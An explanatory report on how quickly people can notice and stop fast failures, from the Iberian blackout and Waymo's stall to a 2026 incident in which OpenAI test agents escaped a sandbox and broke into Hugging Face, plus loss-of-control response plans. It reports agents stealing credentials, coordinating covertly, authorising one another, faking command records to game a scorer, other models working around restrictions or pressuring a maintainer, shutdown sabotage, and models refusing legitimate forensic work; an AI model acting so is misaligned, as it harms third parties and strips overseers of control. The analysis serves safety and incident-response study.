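In the half hour before the collapse, the operators were dealing with a different problem, power swinging back and forth across the grid, which began at 12:03 and again at 12:19. A Spanish government report (2025) lists their actions. They contacted their French counterparts at 12:04 to reduce exports, and they connected extra lines to steady the grid. Because the swings had lowered the voltage in places, they also disconnected at least eight reactors. These steps calmed the swings, but the voltage then rose, so they connected five reactors between 12:26 and 12:28. They also called on a gas-fired power station to help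 control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to connect. At 12:30 the voltage on the main grid was between 410 and 420 kilovolts, a little above the nominal 400, and falling.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise across the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
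| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.6–12:33:22.0 | The frequency falls through all six thresholds for cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:29.7 | Mainland Spain has no voltage |

Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced. When one reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose further until protection systems disconnected another plant. Each disconnection protected one owner's equipment but endangered everyone else's, much as trading firms' separate safety stops removed buyers during the Flash Crash. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) reports that some plants had set their protection to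 trip at voltages the plants were supposed to withstand.

Load shedding worked as designed but did not prevent the Iberian blackout. It disconnected all six blocks of customers in under a second and a half, but it is a remedy for too little generation, and the initial problem was too much voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

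### How long the operators had

The operators had 57 seconds from the start of the voltage rise to the first large disconnection. About 20 seconds later, the voltage exceeded what power plants must withstand, so more disconnections were to be expected from then on. When the rise began, the country was using 58% of its capacity in reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. The rest could have absorbed more, but ENTSO-E's panel found that operators could not connect it manually in time.

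Their earlier actions suggest roughly how long they would have needed. The voltage had started climbing at 12:22, and they connected the first reactor at 12:26 and the fifth at 12:28, so a correction that probably seemed routine took four to six minutes. An urgent alarm might have halved that time, but the response would still have been too slow. A relay that connects a reactor when the voltage crosses a limit has no such delay. EPRI notes that the French operator has automated about half of its comparable equipment, and that 35 devices switched automatically during a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 and helped prevent a collapse. The ENTSO-E panel now recommends automatic reactors.

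Operators had time to act earlier in the day. The first marked voltage variations came at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. If they had called a gas plant then, one that takes an hour and a half to start could have been running by noon. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, although one extra plant may not have been enough.

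EPRI's reviewers listened to recordings of calls between control rooms. The grid operators knew that the south had too few plants able to control voltage, but they said the market's merit order, which runs the cheapest plants first, limited how many more they could call up. The recordings don't show whether they thought they were allowed to depart from it. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own Spanish power plants, paid for the review and have an interest in who is blamed. Still, the operators may have held back because nobody had made their authority clear.

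Operators may also have lost track of the effects of their actions. They carried out more than a hundred manual switching operations that morning, and switched one reactor six times in three hours. Programs that calculate what could go wrong next typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so after several quick changes their latest results may be out of date.

Some grid failures are slower. In July 2025, a broken wire took a major Czech line out of service. Other lines became overloaded a few minutes later, when generation in one area dropped unexpectedly. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025) reports that the whole sequence lasted about eight minutes, by which time the country had lost 28% of its consumption. A prepared operator can carry out a rehearsed step in that time, but would hardly be able to diagnose a fault and then find someone to approve the remedy.

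### Fifteen hours to restart

Spain's grid collapsed in about 90 seconds and took more than 15 hours to rebuild. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators brought in power from France at 12:44 p.m. and from Morocco at 1:04 p.m. They also used hydroelectric stations that can start without outside power, which is called a black start. They built a small island of supply around each source, added customers in steps to keep it stable, and then joined the islands. The southern island lost its supply at 2:34 p.m. and had to start again. Black starts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and telephone systems broke down at power plants and local grid companies.

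About half of the demand was back by 10:30 p.m., and the Spanish transmission grid was fully restored at around four the next morning. Red Eléctrica (2026), the grid operator, counts more than 7,000 remote switching operations in the recovery. People were too slow to prevent the blackout, but the recovery depended on them. Islands, the separately powered sections of the grid, kept failing in ways the restoration plans did not cover, and people had to decide what to connect next.

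### When 1,500 cars need help

A power cut in San Francisco showed that human confirmation can be too slow even when each decision is easy. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city and darkened traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote employee to confirm their choice, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the delays added to the congestion.

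The city held a hearing in March 2026. According to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars in person in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo apologised but would not disclose how many remote operators it had for each car.

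If a hypothetical company has 20 remote operators and each request takes two minutes, together they can handle ten requests a minute. A backlog grows when requests arrive faster than that.

| All numbers invented | Ordinary day | Power cut | Power cut, twice the staff | Power cut, cars ask a quarter as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 6 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Operators | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
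| Most requests handled per minute | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Growth of the queue per minute | none | 10 cars | none, but no slack | none |

After half an hour of the power cut, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that asks for help now will wait half an hour. If power then returns and requests fall back to six a minute, the queue shrinks by only four cars a minute and takes 75 minutes to clear. The operators could spend one minute on each request instead of two, but they would then be checking less when conditions are most unusual.

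The staffing looked generous on the ordinary day because cars normally need help at different times, but in a power cut they all need it at once. The same could happen to a company whose AI agents ask for human approval, if a software update or a failed database causes all of them to request it in the same minute.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the stall an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineering professor Missy Cummings argues that governments should regulate remote assistance. Waymo's main remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This shortens the queue for remote employees by moving the judgement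 to the engineers who write and test the software. It is probably the right choice for a dark traffic light, but it would help less in an earthquake, when the streets may hold obstacles nobody has tested for and more of the questions may really need a person.

### AI in the control room

Utilities and plant owners publish little about the AI in their control rooms. EPRI could not even tell from the public reports which conventional analysis tools the Spanish operators had used. The documented cases of AI in direct control are narrow. In 2018, Google described an AI system that adjusted the cooling of its data centres within limits set by operators, who could return to ordinary control at any time. In early 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa let a learning program run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Both systems adjusted a few known quantities, and public accounts of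 a general-purpose agent with comparable control over a grid or a plant are hard to find.

Governments have nevertheless begun to prepare for wider use. On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is not binding. It covers human decisions on safety-critical actions, fail-safe states and the ability to operate equipment by hand.

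If the first of these meant live approval of every safety-critical action, it would repeat the problem in Spain, where manually operated reactors were too slow. People can decide in advance which protective actions are automatic, as they do with a ship's missile defences, and keep live approval for slower ones. If an AI system had detected the unstable voltage at 10:30 and proposed starting another plant, the operators would have had an hour or more to consider the proposal.

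CISA and its partners also warn that models can drift and that AI can lead to safety processes being bypassed. A model drifts when the equipment changes but the model is not updated to match, for instance after a plant replaces a pump. Technicians often disable a safety sensor for maintenance, and an AI system designed to maximize output might keep recommending that they postpone switching it back on. The separate safety system protects against both problems, provided that the AI cannot change that system's limits or disable its sensors.

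### Skills that fade

The requirement for manual operation can be met only if people still have the skill to do it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn, and leaves them the rare emergencies that demand the most skill. An operator who takes over from a machine every five years, rather than every week, has to remember how to do it under stress, on equipment that may have changed in the meantime.

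Long experience helps operators less when the system changes. EPRI observes that senior grid operators built their intuitions on systems dominated by large spinning generators, and those systems usually gave some warning before they failed. Grids with many solar and wind plants can fail with little warning, and many training simulators can't reproduce how they behave. Unlike North America, Europe has no common standard for training and certifying grid operators.

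Better AI could make it harder to notice that operators are losing practice. If an AI system handles 999 disturbances out of 1,000, the control room's performance will appear to improve each year while its staff get less practice. A utility can counter this by having people run the system by hand on quiet days, but that is somewhat less efficient and carries a small risk of its own.

### When stopping does the damage

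A fail-safe state has to be safe for everyone the system affects. Stopping is usually safe for a chemical reactor and often for a single car, but it was not safe when 1,500 cars stopped on streets that ambulances needed. In Spain, disconnecting was safe for each power plant but disastrous for the grid. If an AI system had been controlling the grid operator's shunt reactors, and someone had switched it off at 12:32 on the day of the blackout, the reactors would have returned to manual control just when manual control was useless. A government-ordered shutdown carries the same danger, and the proposed American AI Kill Switch Act has a clause on disruption to infrastructure.

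Engineers' first solution is a fallback that takes over automatically. For the grid, this could be a relay on each reactor with a fixed voltage limit, which is cruder than the AI but works without an operator. Like the water utility's standby controller, it must be independent of the AI and still work after years of disuse. Several of Spain's planned restarts from hydroelectric stations failed on the day of the blackout. The ENTSO-E panel wants realistic black-start tests at least every three years, joint restoration training, and telephone links that work for 24 hours without the public network.

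Drills show whether staff know their roles and how long each step takes, information that most emergency plans lack. But drills, like tests with planted faults, cover only what someone has imagined. The defence plans in Spain and Portugal, for example, did not cover a fast rise in voltage.

Stopping in stages reduces the damage further. Waymo eventually did this by pausing its service, telling its cars to pull over and park, and bringing them back to their depots in waves. A writer at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some stalled cars were blocking others, so the order in which a company moves them matters. A utility could likewise stop its AI from starting new actions, return one function at a time to older controllers, and disconnect the AI last.

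But removing an AI's access in stages takes time, and a faulty or hostile system keeps some access in the meantime. A utility that suspects sabotage might have to cut off all access at once and accept the disruption. It can reduce that disruption beforehand by limiting what the AI can access and by keeping enough spare equipment and trained staff to run without it. Most of that spare capacity will go unused for years. The ENTSO-E panel's recommendations are voluntary, so national regulators will have to decide whether customers should pay for it.

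## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: how long people took to notice and stop AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and, more than three days later, began stealing internal data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for the public. OpenAI had far more time to intervene than Spain's grid operators, who had less than a minute to head off a blackout, but nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents before the theft. Hugging Face's staff shut them out about two days after it began, without knowing who was running them. OpenAI took another week to find out that the agents were its own.

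The chronology comes mainly from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on July 16, before anyone had identified the attacker. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21 and published a technical report on August 26. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study it had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The study deals almost entirely with July 7 to 13. Its terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. OpenAI is therefore the only source for when it noticed and acted.

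### Three warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the most the models could do. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month.

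All the agents had access to one shared internal service, which they used to download software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began using the service in May to leave messages for one another, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw signs of both the messages and the internet access around that time.

On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and OpenAI's report does not explain why. Heavy agent activity continued until it crashed the service late on July 4.

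The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the flaw they had found and brought a rebuilt version online. Cyber tests resumed on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other responders had described it eight days earlier.

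### From escape to shutdown

The agents were back on the internet within about a day. The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time, were these:

- **July 8, 00:06:** Agents reach the public internet.
- **July 8, 16:01:** Agents set up a new message board.
- **July 10, 09:41:** An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them.
- **July 11, 04:38:** Agents obtain the first internal data from a Hugging Face server.
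- **July 11, 16:07:** Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server.
- **July 13, 14:14:** Agents take their last recorded action there, after Hugging Face has cut network access.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
- **July 19, 12:03:** A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about something else.
- **July 19, 17:37:** OpenAI's responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs.
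- **July 20:** OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face.
- **July 21:** OpenAI tells the public.

The time of the final action comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's reconstruction. It counts about 17,600 actions, of which 7,677 fell on Saturday, July 11, an average of one every 11 seconds. Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected signals during the attack, but the alerts were not raised to the right severity and nobody put them together in time. An AI program that sorts alerts eventually connected them. Hugging Face's first notice dates the detection only to "earlier this week", which most likely means Monday, July 13. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerting had been weak.

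Hugging Face first gave its logs of the attack to commercial AI models for analysis, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team then switched to an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. A company that expects to need AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will do the work.

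Hugging Face could block access to its own systems, but it had no way to stop the agents themselves. It did not know which model was behind them or whom to contact. The agents' tests continued at OpenAI for six more days. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

It is also unclear how much of the attack people stopped. METR found that many agents' runs ended at the same moment early on July 12, including those of every central coordinator it had identified, but it could not establish why. Activity at Hugging Face then fell sharply, a day before the company cut access.

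### The separate event of July 19

The alert that finally set off OpenAI's response was about its own research computers. In a separate test, agents using another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI's account that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

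Without them, though, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn of the break-in. The July 21 disclosure credited OpenAI's security team with discovering the activity internally, but the later report describes no alarm for the break-in itself. Staff investigating the July 19 alert came across Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored elsewhere. When staff contacted Hugging Face, it recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

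Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. The agents made their most serious gains inside OpenAI during that time. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, by 15:59 they controlled an underlying machine, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no attempt by the agents to disable the tool, but a refinery's safety engineers would have kept those credentials out of reach of the system under test.

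OpenAI has not said who decided to stop the runs, when they decided, or when the last run ended. Its report says that responders "began stopping" the runs at 17:37 and that the company had blocked new ones by July 20. OpenAI reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by July 23. It stopped all training and inference related to the model on July 25, then found and shut down one more version on July 29. Responders need a complete list of where a model is running before they can confirm that it has stopped.

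### What the agents were after

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them made contact on the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task, but their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

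Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to end up on the message board.

Some agents questioned whether they had permission, and a few refused to take part. One held back from running code on Hugging Face's servers because its instructions did not cover an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. An approval step only works if the system verifies that a person gave the approval, because otherwise agents can authorise each other.

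The agents also tampered with the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments aimed at the scorer, and it saw little sign of agents trying to deceive people. But investigators depend on these transcripts, and most of the roughly 1,300 were far too long for a person to read. METR had to have GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. METR did not notice the model lying but warned that it might have missed lies.

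### The other cases of 2026

By late July, Anthropic had also reported incidents in which its agents left their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR as cited by The Decoder. On October 9, the company disclosed more incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

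One of these cases began in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A faster response would have let the police discard the tip sooner, but no override could have prevented the submission, because sending a web form takes a second. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Removing access is the sort of remedy that works when a single step completes the harm.

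The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July. During a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replays of the scenario in which the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A model's answers about what it would do are therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

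Observation has limits too. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment test. This makes good behaviour in a test a less reliable sign of how a model behaves elsewhere.

| Incident | Time to detection | Who detected it | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
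| Network scanning at OpenAI, June 27 | About a day after agents gained administrator access | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Staff let the run continue |
| Hugging Face break-in, at Hugging Face | Less than two and a half days after the first data loss | Its AI-assisted monitoring | Cut network access |
| Hugging Face break-in, at OpenAI | Nine days after the first data loss | Staff investigating another alert | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
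| Agents in OpenAI's research computers, July 19 | Six days after agents turned back to OpenAI's network | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Began stopping runs 5 hours 34 minutes later |
| False police tip | About two months, including the time to report it | Anthropic | Suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |

### What failed

The agents took 76 hours to get from the open internet to Hugging Face's internal data. Even a response as slow as the one on July 19 would have prevented the theft if it had begun within the first 70 of those hours, so slow response was not the main problem at OpenAI.

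OpenAI stresses the failure of monitoring. It already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these programs would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, but OpenAI had improved the programs' ability to spot this kind of behaviour by studying this incident, and the next group of agents may behave differently.

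An alert also has to lead to a decision, which did not happen on June 27. The tool worked and the responders understood roughly what the agents were doing, but the staff on duty let them continue. Stopping the run then and finding out why agents were behaving this way would probably have helped more than any later step. On July 5, the people with responsibility lacked information that their colleagues had, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition was also not met.

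The shutdown mechanism worked once people used it, and neither company describes agents resisting it. But it was slow and piecemeal, and OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests across the whole company by task or type of agent. Notification failed mostly because of the other failures. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it connected its agents to the break-in, but by then Hugging Face had spent a week dealing with an attacker it could not identify.

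### The companies and their critics

The companies emphasise how limited the damage was. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and noze reports confirmed access to five datasets, which held solutions to security tests. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected. It also points out that the models ran without the protections used in its commercial products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding the standard ChatGPT instructions and software controls could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

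This is more reassuring for ChatGPT's users than for everyone else, because developers first run their newest and least understood models in internal tests, often with safeguards off. Hugging Face had never agreed to be part of such a test.

Forlini concluded that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and noted that the company had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted the details released so that others could study them, and he also wanted $100 million of computing power for cyber defence (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). METR asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

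Lawmakers in Washington introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The warnings in May and June will presumably matter to that claim. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

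The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) adds that some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply to the kind of testing during which these agents escaped, because it exempts research.

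### The thirty-minute rule

OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and now requires reasoning monitors on all training and testing where its stronger models use tools. It also paused part of its training. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, was still on hold.

The change most relevant to human control is that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish, within 30 minutes of being paged, that a severe alert is false. Previously, someone had to find a reason to stop. On June 27 the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause. On July 19, a page at 12:03 would have led to a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

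Both results hold only if a person or program would have classed the alert as severe. The July 19 alert concerned unusual activity by internal accounts, and nobody at first connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI is also working on systems that would end a test if the people it pages do not answer, and its stated goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Such a shutdown would work like a stock exchange's circuit breaker, except that it would depend on OpenAI's monitors judging what an agent is trying to do instead of on a price.

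## Plans for responding to an AI loss-of-control emergency

OpenAI's thirty-minute rule covers activity that the company can stop itself. If agents were running on computers their developer did not control, other companies and governments would also have to act, and would first have to agree that there was an emergency. Planning for that situation is recent. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to prepare for AI emergencies, including loss of control, by borrowing from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats whose form and timing they can't know. The more detailed proposals date from 2025 and 2026.

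### RAND's plan, stage by stage

In a July 2025 RAND report, Somani and colleagues followed an incident from detection through escalation to containment and mitigation, and found gaps at every stage.

| Stage | Main gap | Asked of developers | Asked of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and what the best warning signs are | Standardise tests and make them more reliable | Agree on a definition and detection criteria with developers, and track computing resources |
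| Escalation | No clear threshold exists for starting an emergency response | Write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly | Consider mandatory incident reports, and protect whistleblowers |
| Containment and mitigation | Firewalls and other ordinary security tools may not be enough | Prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible | Help protect model weights from theft |

Detection is especially hard for open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's knowledge. Tracking computing resources might reveal thousands of copies working together, but a handful would be hard to notice.

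The missing threshold is the most serious of these gaps because every step after detection depends on it. A stock exchange can halt trading at a 7% fall without debate because the threshold was set in advance. AI has no agreed figure or event of this kind, so the people on duty have to work out what is happening while also deciding what should trigger a response. OpenAI's staff were in roughly this position on June 27, 2026, when they understood what their agents were doing and let the test continue.

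Existing laws offer some triggers, but mostly late ones. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, and the EU's AI Act, and found that the triggers in both usually require harm to have happened already. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A developer may know that its weights were stolen but have no way to see what the thief does with them. SB 53 makes one clear exception to the harm requirement, for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls.

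Gomez and colleagues propose escalating three kinds of events immediately, without proof of harm: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the escape of model weights, and a developer's loss of control. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

They then tested eight criteria, including this list, on ten cases. Five cases warranted international coordination, two an alert and three no international response. The loss-of-control case, in which an autonomous agent acted on misaligned goals, warranted only an alert. Listing "loss of control" as an automatic trigger therefore does little until someone defines how a developer would know that it had lost control.

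### A warning scale, and where July 2026 falls on it

A graded scale could prompt people to prepare before an emergency. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) proposed one in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It distinguishes indicators, which are kinds of behaviour to watch for, from indications, which are documented cases of that behaviour.

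Their seven indicators are scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. The levels depend on how often and where these appear, and in what combination.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
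| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in one system, or growing frequency and sophistication |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
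| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, and harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the level at the time. The Hugging Face break-in five months later fits Level 3 best, because two indicators in one system are enough for that level. OpenAI's agents used credentials and computers that nobody had given them, which is unauthorised acquisition of resources, and some faked records of their commands, which is deception.

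The incident arguably meets Level 4. The definition of manipulation includes coordination between AI systems that circumvents human control, and about 1,200 agents had made contact on a message board, which would be a third indicator. Hugging Face also suffered measurable harm. But incidents of this kind were not widespread, and the wording doesn't make clear how many of the Level 4 criteria a case must meet. The faked records also may not count as strategic concealment, since the agents aimed them at an automatic scorer, not people.

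Others might choose Level 2 or lower, because the agents were taking an internal test with some safeguards off. The level depends on whether "real use" refers to the model or to the systems it affects, since Hugging Face's servers were in real use.

On June 27, the misbehaviour that responders had found was still inside OpenAI's research network, which makes it Level 1, or "low", judged by location alone. Yet that was the day when stopping the test would probably have done the most good. The scale is better suited to tracking overall risk from month to month than to guiding an engineer on call. None of its levels specifies a required action or who is authorised to take it.

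### Gruetzemacher's framework

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 framework starts from the point where people have confirmed that an AI system is outside their control. It first distinguishes cases where regaining control would be impossible from those where it would be extremely costly. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only worthwhile work is prevention beforehand. If it is extremely costly, people need a plan, which depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

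Control can be lost by accident, without any AI system trying to escape it. Many trading agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, or a country might rely on AI for so long that nobody can run its services without it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such cases, because breaking the connection between systems stops fast chain reactions. Circuit breakers suit the trading agents much better than the dependent country, where breaking the connection would also cut off the services.

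In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against human control and adapts to what people do. Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures, with more senior officials authorising each step. People would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone, since the system might wait for them to relax.

The measures fall into three classes:

- **Class 0** measures stay within a single facility, such as isolating a system or ending a test.
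- **Class 1** measures disrupt infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions or separating networks.
- **Class 2** measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Gruetzemacher expects that they would probably affect billions of people through disrupted medical care, food and water, and reserves them for an imminent loss of human power over the future.

Gruetzemacher's examples of a Class 0 incident include a rogue agent that attacks outside systems from a data centre until people detect and terminate it. Something similar happened at OpenAI two months later.

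Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a stronger class of measures when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage those measures would do. Taken literally, this means waiting until much of the harm has happened. Comparing the cost of acting with the expected harm would be better. Suppose that shutting down several cloud regions would cost 2 billion euros, and that officials see a 10% chance of the incident causing 50 billion euros of damage if they don't act (all figures invented). The expected damage is 5 billion euros, so the shutdown is worth ordering before any harm occurs, provided it would work. But nine out of ten such shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and an official would have to defend each of them.

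### After containment

Containment limits the damage, but the AI system may survive it. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that has hidden pieces of its weights on home computers, along with a program that reads the news. When reports suggest that people are lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the model. People therefore need to complete another step, threat neutralization, before restoring normal service.

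For this step, Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a diagnostic safe mode. RAND researcher Michael Vermeer proposes building an AI to hunt down the remaining copies, though it might need as much freedom as the system it was pursuing. The surest methods are to keep some restrictions indefinitely or to replace the infrastructure. OpenAI had a mild form of this problem in July, when it found one more version of its research model running four days after it had stopped all work on the model.

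Resilience, the last part of the framework, aims to keep recovery possible and to help people survive containment. Recovery would be easier, for instance, if robots stopped working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renewed their authorisation. Stockpiles and backup supplies would help people survive containment, and they also make the threat of a shutdown more credible, because leaders are more likely to order one if they know that people will still have food and medicine.

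The evidence for these proposals is uneven. Laboratory results suggest that a system might resist shutdown. In a Palisade Research experiment described by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and clearer instructions reduced such behaviour in some models without eliminating it. Circuit breakers have a long record in markets and power grids, but those systems are much simpler than a general-purpose AI. The framework as a whole has not been tested in a catastrophic loss of control. The boundaries between its classes rest on judgement, as does Gruetzemacher's expectation that resilience would deter a hostile AI from attempting a takeover.

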